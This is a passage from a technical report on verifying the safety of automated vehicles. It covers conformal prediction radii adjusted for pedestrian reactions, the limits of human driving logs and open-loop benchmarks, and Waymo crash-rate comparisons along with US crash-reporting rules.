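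Adaptive conformal methods widen the radius after misses and narrow it after successes, so they can follow changes in behaviour. But they control only the long-run average rate of misses, and many of those misses could come soon after a change of plan.

### Enlarging the radius before each change

The 2025 method adds an allowance for people's reactions before the new plan goes into service. It assumes a known sensitivity constant $\beta$. If the car's plan changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the same pedestrian's path must shift by at most

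$$\beta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|,$$

where $\|\pi'-\pi\|$ is the largest change in the car's control at any step. The method then works in rounds:

1. Start with a radius $r_0$ that is known to be safe, and compute a plan for it.
2. Carry out this plan many times without changing it, and record the prediction errors.
3. Compute the calibrated radius $q$ from these errors.
4. Find the smallest new radius $r$ that is at least $q + \beta\,\|\pi^*(r)-\pi\|$, where $\pi^*(r)$ is the best plan for radius $r$ and $\pi$ is the current plan.
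5. Switch to $\pi^*(r)$, if the planner can find such a plan, and return to step 2.

Changing the plan from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ shifts a pedestrian's path by at most $\beta\|\pi'-\pi\|$. A pedestrian whose error was at most $q$ under the old plan therefore has an error of at most $q + \beta\|\pi'-\pi\|$ under the new one. At least 90% of pedestrians were within $q$, so at least 90% are within the enlarged radius. The guarantee therefore covers the new plan before any pedestrian has encountered it.

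Suppose the calibrated radius is 1.2 m, $\beta$ is 3 m for each m/s of change in the car's speed, and the new plan changes the speed by up to 0.1 m/s. The new radius is $1.2 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.5$ m.

Step 4 is circular, because the new plan depends on the radius and the radius depends on how much the plan changes. A computer can search for the solution by trying different radii, but each trial requires a new plan. A faster way is to assume that the plan changes by at most $L_U$ for each metre of radius. With $\kappa = \beta L_U$ and a current radius of $r_j$, the new radius is

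$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} \ \text{ if } q \le r_j, \qquad r_{j+1} = \frac{q-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} \ \text{ if } q > r_j.$$

The second formula requires $\kappa < 1$. In the example, let the starting radius be 2 m and $L_U$ be 0.2, so $\kappa = 0.6$. The first formula gives $(1.2+0.6\times 2)/1.6 = 1.5$ m, as before. If the next round produced a calibrated radius of 1.6 m, the second formula would raise the radius to 1.75 m. The increase is 2.5 times the 0.1 m shortfall because a larger radius changes the plan, and the radius must also allow for that change.

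### When the radius settles

A radius $r^*$ is a fixed point if the plan made for it produces errors whose true 90% level is $r^*$. The team then has no reason to change the plan, much as with a performatively stable policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that, apart from calibration error, each round multiplies the distance to $r^*$ by at most $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ when the radius shrinks and $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ when it grows. Their condition for convergence is $\kappa < 1/3$, which keeps the larger factor below 1.

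If calibration errors never exceed $C$, the radius eventually stays within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of the fixed point. With $\kappa = 0.2$, that distance is $2.5C$.

The safety guarantee for each round doesn't depend on this condition. If $\kappa$ is too large, the radius may keep changing and the car may stay slow or take long detours, but every new plan still includes its allowance.

### A simulated pedestrian and five simulated drones

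In the first experiment, a car and a pedestrian moved for five seconds. The prediction program modeled the pedestrian as walking straight ahead at 0.5 m/s, but the simulated pedestrian also moved away from the car, faster when the car was close. Each round had 1,000 runs, with an allowed failure probability of 10% and a confidence level of 95%.

With the allowance, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. With recalibration every round but no allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled. Methods that kept the first calibration used a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to almost zero. A loss of coverage means the pedestrian left the predicted area, which isn't the same as a collision, particularly as this pedestrian always moved away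 from the car.

In the second experiment, a drone flew among five others. Its radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and about 1 m after five, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.7. The researchers used $\kappa = 0.6$, which violates their condition for convergence. The radius could still have settled, because the relevant factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ as long as the radius only shrinks, and here that is 0.75, which is below 1.

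The drone experiment is weak evidence for safety. No method had a collision, even those without an allowance, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

The calibration also guarantees less than the researchers intended. They calibrated a radius for each of the five drones and used the largest, so that safety would hold for all five at once. But a 90% guarantee for each drone implies only a 50% guarantee for all five. In the simulation, coverage stayed above 90%. Calibrating on the largest of the five errors in each run would give a valid joint guarantee.

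### Guarantees that hold only at the end

Earlier iterative methods omit the allowance and rely on the process converging. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning a robot's path and calibrating predictions of how people will move given that plan. In simulated crowds, it struck a good balance between efficiency, social awareness and reliable uncertainty estimates compared with previous methods. However, its guarantee holds only after convergence, which may not occur.

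Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove convergence under a condition similar to $\kappa < 1$. One constant limits how far the distribution of paths shifts when the margin changes, another limits how far the margin changes when the distribution shifts, and their product must be below 1. To avoid sudden changes, each update moves the margin only part of the way to its newly calibrated value. The method starts with no margin, and the guarantee covers only the distribution the process finally reaches.

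The test used simulated vehicles that crossed each other's paths. The target was for predictions to be wrong by more than the margin at most 15% of the time with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Margin | Collisions, two vehicles | Misses, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Misses, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | – | 35.2% | – |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
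| Recalibrated four times | 0.5% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Same, with retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 0% | 7.1% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three. With two, it sometimes caused a deadlock. So an engineer can't assume that reactions always push the error in the same direction. Repeated calibration came much closer to the target in both cases. But with three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again when the researchers continued past four rounds. The process had stopped near an unstable fixed point.

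The first row shows why this method is difficult to use around people. The first round of data collection runs without a margin, and in simulation 43% of two-vehicle runs in that round had a collision.

### Changes from outside, and teams of robots

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes that the controller doesn't cause. It assumes that an observable condition, such as traffic density, indicates the car's type of environment. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, generates prediction errors for the observed conditions. The planner calibrates its radius on these synthetic errors and adds a margin for the difference between the synthetic and real distributions.

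In a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, the researchers trained the model on five environments and tested it on those and five others. With the extra margin, the method kept near-perfect safety and reached the 90% coverage target in all ten. Synthetic data without the margin led to some safety violations when the car couldn't replan on the way. Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, but the simulated car acts every eighth of a second, so that figure alone doesn't show that the method can keep up.

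The guarantee requires a limit on the distance between the synthetic and real error distributions, and estimating that limit takes some real data from the same or similar conditions. Rahaman and colleagues leave people's reactions to the car for future work. If pedestrians change their behaviour because of the new plan, traffic density may stay the same, in which case the planner could not detect that its synthetic data are out of date.

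Cherenson and Panagou extend the method with allowances to teams of cooperating robots. Each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin, and changing one margin can affect the errors of every class. They combine the errors in each mission into one score per class, so the robots in a mission may influence each other as long as the missions are independent. If no robot is allowed to exceed its margin, the score is the largest error in the class, which avoids the problem in the five-drone experiment.

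Their method returns to its cautious starting margins if the calibrated error is above the current margin and the sensitivity is 1 or more. In that case no larger margin can work, because each extra unit of margin adds at least one unit to the required allowance.

In one simulated task, six drones carried a load. The researchers calculated sensitivities of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two classes from the drones' control equations and known force limits. None of the paired simulations exceeded these values. In a formation-flying task, coverage fell below the 90% target when they left out the allowance for reactions.

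| Method | Guarantee during updates | Guarantee after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Chosen safety level for each new plan | Same level |
| *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* | None | Chosen safety level |
| Binny and Dixit | None | Chosen safety level, for the final distribution |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Chosen safety level for outside changes within the assumed limit, none for reactions | No repeated updates |
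| Cherenson and Panagou | Chosen coverage level for each class of robot | Same level |

### Would the assumptions hold for real people?

The guarantees during updates depend on a sensitivity constant, $\beta$. Engineers can calculate it for robots they programmed, but not for pedestrians, because nobody has equations for how pedestrians behave. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive $\beta$ from limits on how strongly each party's next position depends on the current positions and controls. Because these effects compound at every step, $\beta$ grows exponentially with the length of the run.

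Even for the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 190 if the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 m/s would add 19 m to the radius. But the pedestrian reacts with a speed of at most 1 m/s for five seconds, so no change in the car's plan could shift the pedestrian's path by more than 10 m.

They suggest estimating $\beta$ from data instead. This involves comparing people's paths under plans made for a range of radii and taking the steepest change. Under suitable assumptions, this gives a valid limit with slightly lower confidence. But it means trying plans with small radii on real people before the method has certified them. The proof also compares the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two plans. A simulator can make that comparison by repeating a run with the same random numbers, but a real crossing happens only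 once. People may also respond suddenly, like the pedestrians who didn't react until a car was cautious at 10% of crossings. Tests on either side of such a jump would give a steep slope only if their radii were close together.

A safe starting plan may be hard to find as well. The proposed solution is a radius large enough to be valid for any permissible plan, but on a narrow street this may leave the car no way through. Extreme caution can also change how people behave, as in the example of the cautious car. Evidence for the starting plan would have to come from another source, such as trials with a safety driver.

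The method then needs repeated trials. Twenty rounds of 1,000 runs, as in the car-pedestrian experiment, would be 20,000 encounters with real people, and a 10% failure probability would allow the car to come too close in 2,000 of them. Each update also has a 5% chance of being based on a misleading log. To have 95% confidence in all 20 updates together, a team would have to cut that chance to 0.25% per update, which doubles the minimum from 150 runs to 300. The runs must also be independent, but on many streets the same few people would meet the car every day.

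The method also assumes that behaviour depends only on the current plan, but pedestrians who meet the car regularly may take weeks to get used to it. The allowance is proportional to the change in the plan, so it shrinks to zero as the plan settles and doesn't cover this slow adaptation. A team could add a fixed margin for drift, say 0.1 m per round, but would have to justify that number separately. It could also keep recording errors after the last update, but this would reveal the drift only after people had begun to behave differently.

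## What do logs of human driving show about an automated driver?

Trials with a real automated car are slow and put people at risk, but recordings of human driving already exist in enormous quantities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives an idea of the difference. In the places where the company Waymo ran driverless taxis from 2021 to 2024, its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, while human drivers covered about 222 billion. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation.)

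Researchers call recordings of everyday driving naturalistic driving data. The data may come from sensors on a car, cameras above a junction or, in much less detail, police crash reports. In this report's terms, the human driver is the logging policy and the automated driver is the new controller.

### Four uses of a human log

People use these logs for different purposes, and each use needs its own assumptions before it supports a claim about an automated car.

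| Use | What the log supplies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Human crashes per mile | The human and automated figures count the same kinds of crash on comparable roads |
| Exposure | How often situations such as cut-ins arise | They arise equally often around the automated car |
| Traffic model | How other road users behave | They behave the same way near the automated car, and the model is accurate for rare behaviour |
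| Training and scoring | What a human did in each recorded situation | The log covers the situations the planner gets into and records what the human reacted to |

A benchmark of human crash rates contains no information about the automated car, whose crash rate has to come from its own driving. The two rates must also use the same unit. Waymo gives the example of US police reports for 2022, which list 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet whose cars crashed 2.5 times per million miles would look a quarter better than human drivers by that figure, but a third worse by the first.

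For exposure, engineers break the crash rate down by situation:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_k f_k\, c_k,$$

where $f_k$ is how often situation $k$ arises per mile and $c_k$ is the controller's probability of crashing in it. They can take $f_k$ from human logs and estimate $c_k$ on a test track or in simulation. Suppose other cars cut in ahead of a human driver once every 10 miles, and the automated car crashes in one cut-in out of a million. The formula gives one such crash per 10 million miles. But if the automated car leaves longer gaps and drivers cut in three times as often, the true rate is three times as high. The sum also leaves out any situation that only an automated car gets into.

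### What human drivers rarely do

Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS comparison, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that rate, a log of 10,000 miles has a 4% chance of containing at least one crash. Near-crashes are more common but still make up a tiny part of ordinary driving, so even a very large log can have few examples of a driver recovering from a dangerous position.

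The people who prepare a dataset may remove some of the remaining examples. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built driving tests from 100 hours of roadside video of 15 junctions in Beijing. It scored each recorded path for completeness and compliance with traffic rules, then discarded scenarios with low scores. This gives clean data for a test, but a team that used the selected clips to estimate how often people break traffic rules would get too low a figure. *DriveE2E* used roadside cameras because sensors on a car have a limited range and can't see behind other vehicles, so car-mounted logs miss some of the traffic.

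An automated planner also makes mistakes that humans don't. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such mistakes can take a planner into states that are rare in its human training data, so its concentrability coefficient can be high. One remedy, used in the ChauffeurNet planner, was to add artificial disturbances to the recorded paths so that the planner could learn to recover. This can improve the planner, but the added examples are constructed, so they aren't evidence of how often a recovery succeeds on the road.

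Records of human crashes have a similar gap, because they contain only crashes that happened with people driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence about the crashes that humans have, but not about new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

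### Causes missing from the record

Drivers react to things that a log may not include, such as a siren, a wave of the hand or a pedestrian's gaze. When these are missing, estimates from the log of what an action does can be badly wrong.

Suppose a log records each pedestrian's position but not whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Drivers notice phone use and usually slow down for distracted pedestrians.

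| Pedestrian | Share of encounters | Drivers who slow down | Near-miss rate if the driver slows | Near-miss rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 20% | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Attentive | 80% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Slowing down makes every encounter safer, but drivers in the log slowed mostly in the dangerous ones, so the near-miss rate is 1.4% when they slowed and 0.5% when they didn't. A model learned from this log would predict a near-miss rate of 0.5% for a car that never slows, when the true rate would be 2.2%. For a car that always slows, it would predict 1.4%, when the true rate would be 0.5%.

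Importance sampling wouldn't correct these predictions, because the drivers reacted to a cue missing from the logs. To measure the effect of slowing, the team would have to record the pedestrians' attention or run trials in which the car randomly slows or doesn't.

A planner can also learn the wrong cause even when the right one is in the log. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) discusses planners that mainly extend the car's own past motion. A car that has been braking usually continues to brake, so this shortcut matches the recorded driver well even if the planner hasn't learned why the driver braked. In earlier work by Li and co-authors, a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic, equalled the best planners of the time on a standard set of recordings.

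A planner can score well on the original recordings by simply continuing the car's past motion. Zhou and colleagues therefore took one second of recorded motion and added destinations the driver hadn't chosen, such as a left turn where the driver went straight, so that continuing the past motion would no longer work. A planner that combined imitation with practice in a simulator was safer and more adaptable than one trained by imitation alone.

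### Traffic that can't react

Open-loop evaluation compares a planner's output with a recording, without letting that output change what happens next. The simplest score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human took. Other tests check whether the planned path would have hit anything, but they use log replay, in which every other vehicle moves exactly as recorded.

Replay becomes unreliable as soon as the tested car does something the recorded driver didn't. Suppose the recorded driver kept going at 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind at the same speed. If the tested car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the replayed car behind keeps going and hits it after 2.75 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make a dangerous maneuver look safe, which is a worse error. A tested car that cuts in sharply may just fit into the recorded gap,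 while a real driver might have swerved or braked dangerously in response. Replay also can't show whether other drivers would move into the larger gaps that a cautious car leaves.

Some closed-loop tests share this limitation. In *DriveE2E*, the tested car's decisions determine what it sees next, but the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths. Yu and colleagues used recorded paths because they considered existing models of reactive traffic immature and sometimes unstable at busy junctions.

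*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well open-loop scores can substitute for closed-loop ones. The paper collects published results for 15 planners, eight of which have scores on the same two benchmarks.

The open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a single planned path of four seconds against replayed traffic:

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

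NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays within the drivable area. TTC stands for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. The closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in a simulator with traffic that reacts. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

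The table gives the rank correlation of each open-loop measure with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 means that both put the planners in the same order.

| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Full NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
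| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |

A planner's distance from the human path did not correlate significantly with how well it drove in closed loop. A useful distance measure would have a strong negative correlation, since a smaller distance is supposed to be better. The NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop driving much better, so it's reasonable to use it to choose which planners to put through a slower test.

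It is much weaker as evidence of safety. With eight planners, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.90 and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision measure, so the data don't show that progress is the better predictor. The same planner's driving score can also vary by about five points between runs, which is more than the gap between some planners ranked next to each other. The planners also differed in their sensors and training data.

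The driving score also doesn't measure the probability of a crash. Multiplying progress by the drivable-area measure, without collisions, gave the same correlation of 0.90. The planner that ranked first in the simulator scored 98.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in the open-loop test, but it completed only 70% of its routes without a violation.

The planner SafeDrive had the best open-loop results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but ranked fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also state that the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Unless SafeDrive's score came from a different version, slow-driving penalties can't explain its low rank. Another possible cause is that small deviations add up over a whole route, which a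 four-second test can't detect. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Simulated drivers and their errors

Reactive simulation solves the replay problem by replacing the recorded vehicles with driver models. The result then depends on how good these models are and how realistic the simulated images given to the tested car are.

The way a simulator draws other vehicles can change how safe a planner appears. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the same planner through 54 simulated encounters with one other vehicle, once with each of two methods of drawing that vehicle. The vehicle's planned movements were the same both times. With the older method, which left visual errors on sides of the vehicle that the original recording hadn't captured, the planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs. With a more complete image, it avoided one in 34. The simulator may therefore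 have caused most of the collisions in the first test. But there were no matching encounters with a real car, so the higher figure doesn't measure safety on the road.

Errors in driver models are harder to see. Engineers usually predict a driver's average response and add random variation with a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, compared such models with data from human and automated cars. They counted accelerations more than five predicted standard deviations from the prediction. On average, these were about 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian model implied. Their alternative gives the chance of exceeding $\sigma$ predicted standard deviations as

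$$\delta(\sigma) = \Big(1 + \frac{\sigma}{a}\Big)^{1/k},$$

with $a > 0$ and $k < 0$ fitted to the data. It falls much more slowly than the Gaussian.

The factor of 71,000 combines two errors, one in the predicted spread and one in the assumed Gaussian shape. For the Waymo recordings, the fitted values are $a = 4.111$ and $k = -0.230$, which put 3% of accelerations beyond five predicted standard deviations. The fitted curve's actual standard deviation is about 2.1 times the predicted one. A Gaussian with the correct spread would put 1.6% there, so most of the gap at this point comes from the poor prediction of the spread. For human drivers at one German motorway site, the fitted curve has nearly the right spread but still puts about 2,000 times as much probability beyond five predicted standard deviations as a matching Gaussian does, so the problem for those drivers is the shape of the distribution.

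In simulation, the new distribution produced crash rates consistent with real statistics. This is a useful check on the overall rate, but a model can match that rate and still be wrong about which situations lead to crashes. It can also be accurate for human traffic and wrong about how the same people behave around an automated car. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and found that the gap between simulation and road testing was among the main unsolved problems.

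### Do people drive differently near automated cars?

There is measured evidence that they do, but the studies disagree about how. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes that Waymo cars had recorded in several US cities. Each involved a car changing lanes and the car behind it in the new lane. A clustering algorithm sorted the drivers into two groups, labelled cooperative and defective. Cooperative lane changers moved across more slowly and gently, and cooperative drivers behind them braked harder and slowed down.

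Their counts make it possible to compare how humans behaved towards other humans and towards Waymo cars.

| Human driver | Other car | Lane changes | Cooperative humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | Human behind | 5,397 | 56.9% |
| Changing lanes | Waymo behind | 1,706 | 61.4% |
| Behind | Human changing lanes | 5,397 | 25.5% |
| Behind | Waymo changing lanes | 533 | 32.5% |

People were more cooperative towards Waymo cars in both roles, by 4.5 and 7 percentage points. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the events were independent. But the comparison doesn't adjust for speed, traffic or place, and Waymo cars may change lanes in different conditions from human drivers. The label is also ambiguous, since a driver who brakes hard may be polite or may have had no choice. Because the dataset contains inaccuracies, Chung and colleagues present the study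 as a demonstration of a method.

They also review earlier experiments, most of them small. In field trials by Zhao and co-authors (not the group behind *RECAST*), people followed an automated car differently only when they could recognize it as automated. If this holds generally, results from tests with an unmarked car may not apply to one with visible roof sensors, and people's responses could change again when a company redesigns its vehicles.

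Other results conflict on how people drive around automated cars. Soni and co-authors tested 18 drivers and found that they accepted smaller gaps around automated cars and kept shorter headways, but showed no significant difference in car-following. Zhang and co-authors studied larger sets of ordinary traffic recordings and found that people followed automated cars at shorter and steadier distances. Shorter distances leave less time to brake, but Mahdinia and co-authors, who tested nine drivers, reported a lower crash risk and smoother traffic when people followed an automated car.

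Crash records are partial evidence of the overall effect. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars, while crashes in which the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead were 91% rarer. If people do follow these cars more closely, something else, perhaps smoother braking, has more than offset the added risk of being hit from behind. An analyst who built a traffic model from human logs would still need to decide which of the conflicting responses to include.

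### How many miles would prove it?

Logs of the automated system's own driving avoid most of these problems because they record the states that its errors lead to, the causes it actually reacts to, and other people's real responses. Analysts can calculate the crash rate directly from these logs, without a model, but serious crashes are so rare that their rate is hard to estimate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this point in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. US drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or $r = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. The Clopper-Pearson limit for a record without failures gives the number of miles $n$ without a death that would rule out this rate with 95% confidence:

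$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3.00}{r} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The car would also have to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing. If its death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of none. A trial that allowed one death would need 435 million miles.

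### A fleet with 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
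| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's number, but it doesn't complete their test. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths statistically, and it doesn't report deaths separately. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes motorways and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

The evidence on serious injuries is strong even though it rests on very few crashes. The published percentages imply that the automated driver had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%, allowing for chance variation in a count of three.

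The benchmark for reported injuries depends more on judgement. Waymo raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

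An independent comparison makes it less likely that Waymo's choices explain the whole difference. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. By city, the rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco it was 35% lower.

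Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the 35% figure, because the two comparisons cover different outcomes and periods and use different benchmarks. Quoting a single percentage for how much safer the cars are can therefore mislead.

All these results describe the service as Waymo operates it. Its cars can request help from a remote human in unusual situations, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the service is limited to urban roads mapped in advance. Claims about motorways or snowy cities would need other evidence.

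For a verifier, the largest limitation is that the software changed while the miles accumulated. The total combines many releases, so it is an average over several controllers, weighted by the miles each one drove. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months. If a new release at the start of April had doubled the crash rate, the total rate by the end of June would have risen by only about 18%.

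Testing each release separately is possible for the more common outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that a release causes fewer serious injuries than the human benchmark, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury, which takes around four weeks at the recent pace. Ruling out a death rate as high as the old national one would take well over a year of driving without a death or a software change. Data from earlier releases can shorten these periods only if other evidence shows that the new release is no more dangerous than they were.

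### What companies have to report

US rules produce only some of the data for such comparisons. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Since 2014, California has required reports from companies that test self-driving cars. According to IIHS, neither system requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive, or how many of those miles had a human at the wheel. The federal order was mainly meant to help the agency find defects and enforce recalls.

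Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies don't. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars, but couldn't calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage.

The definition of a reportable crash also changed when an amendment to the order took effect after June 16, 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Before then, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash, so a later fall in reported minor crashes could come from the new rule. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are a safer basis for comparison, because companies still have to report them.

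Waymo decides whether a release is ready using a safety case, not the crash comparison. A safety case is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with test results as evidence. The company sets acceptance criteria for each release in advance and later uses crash data from the road to check the process. Researchers have agreed on good practices for such crash comparisons, called the RAVE checklist, which is being developed into an international standard. The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal differences in miles per crash can correspond to very different reductions in risk.

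Better federal data would also save much work. Teoh and colleagues had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, then judge the remaining incidents from written descriptions. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on were comparable with police-reported crashes involving human drivers. They warn that this method will become impractical as fleets grow.
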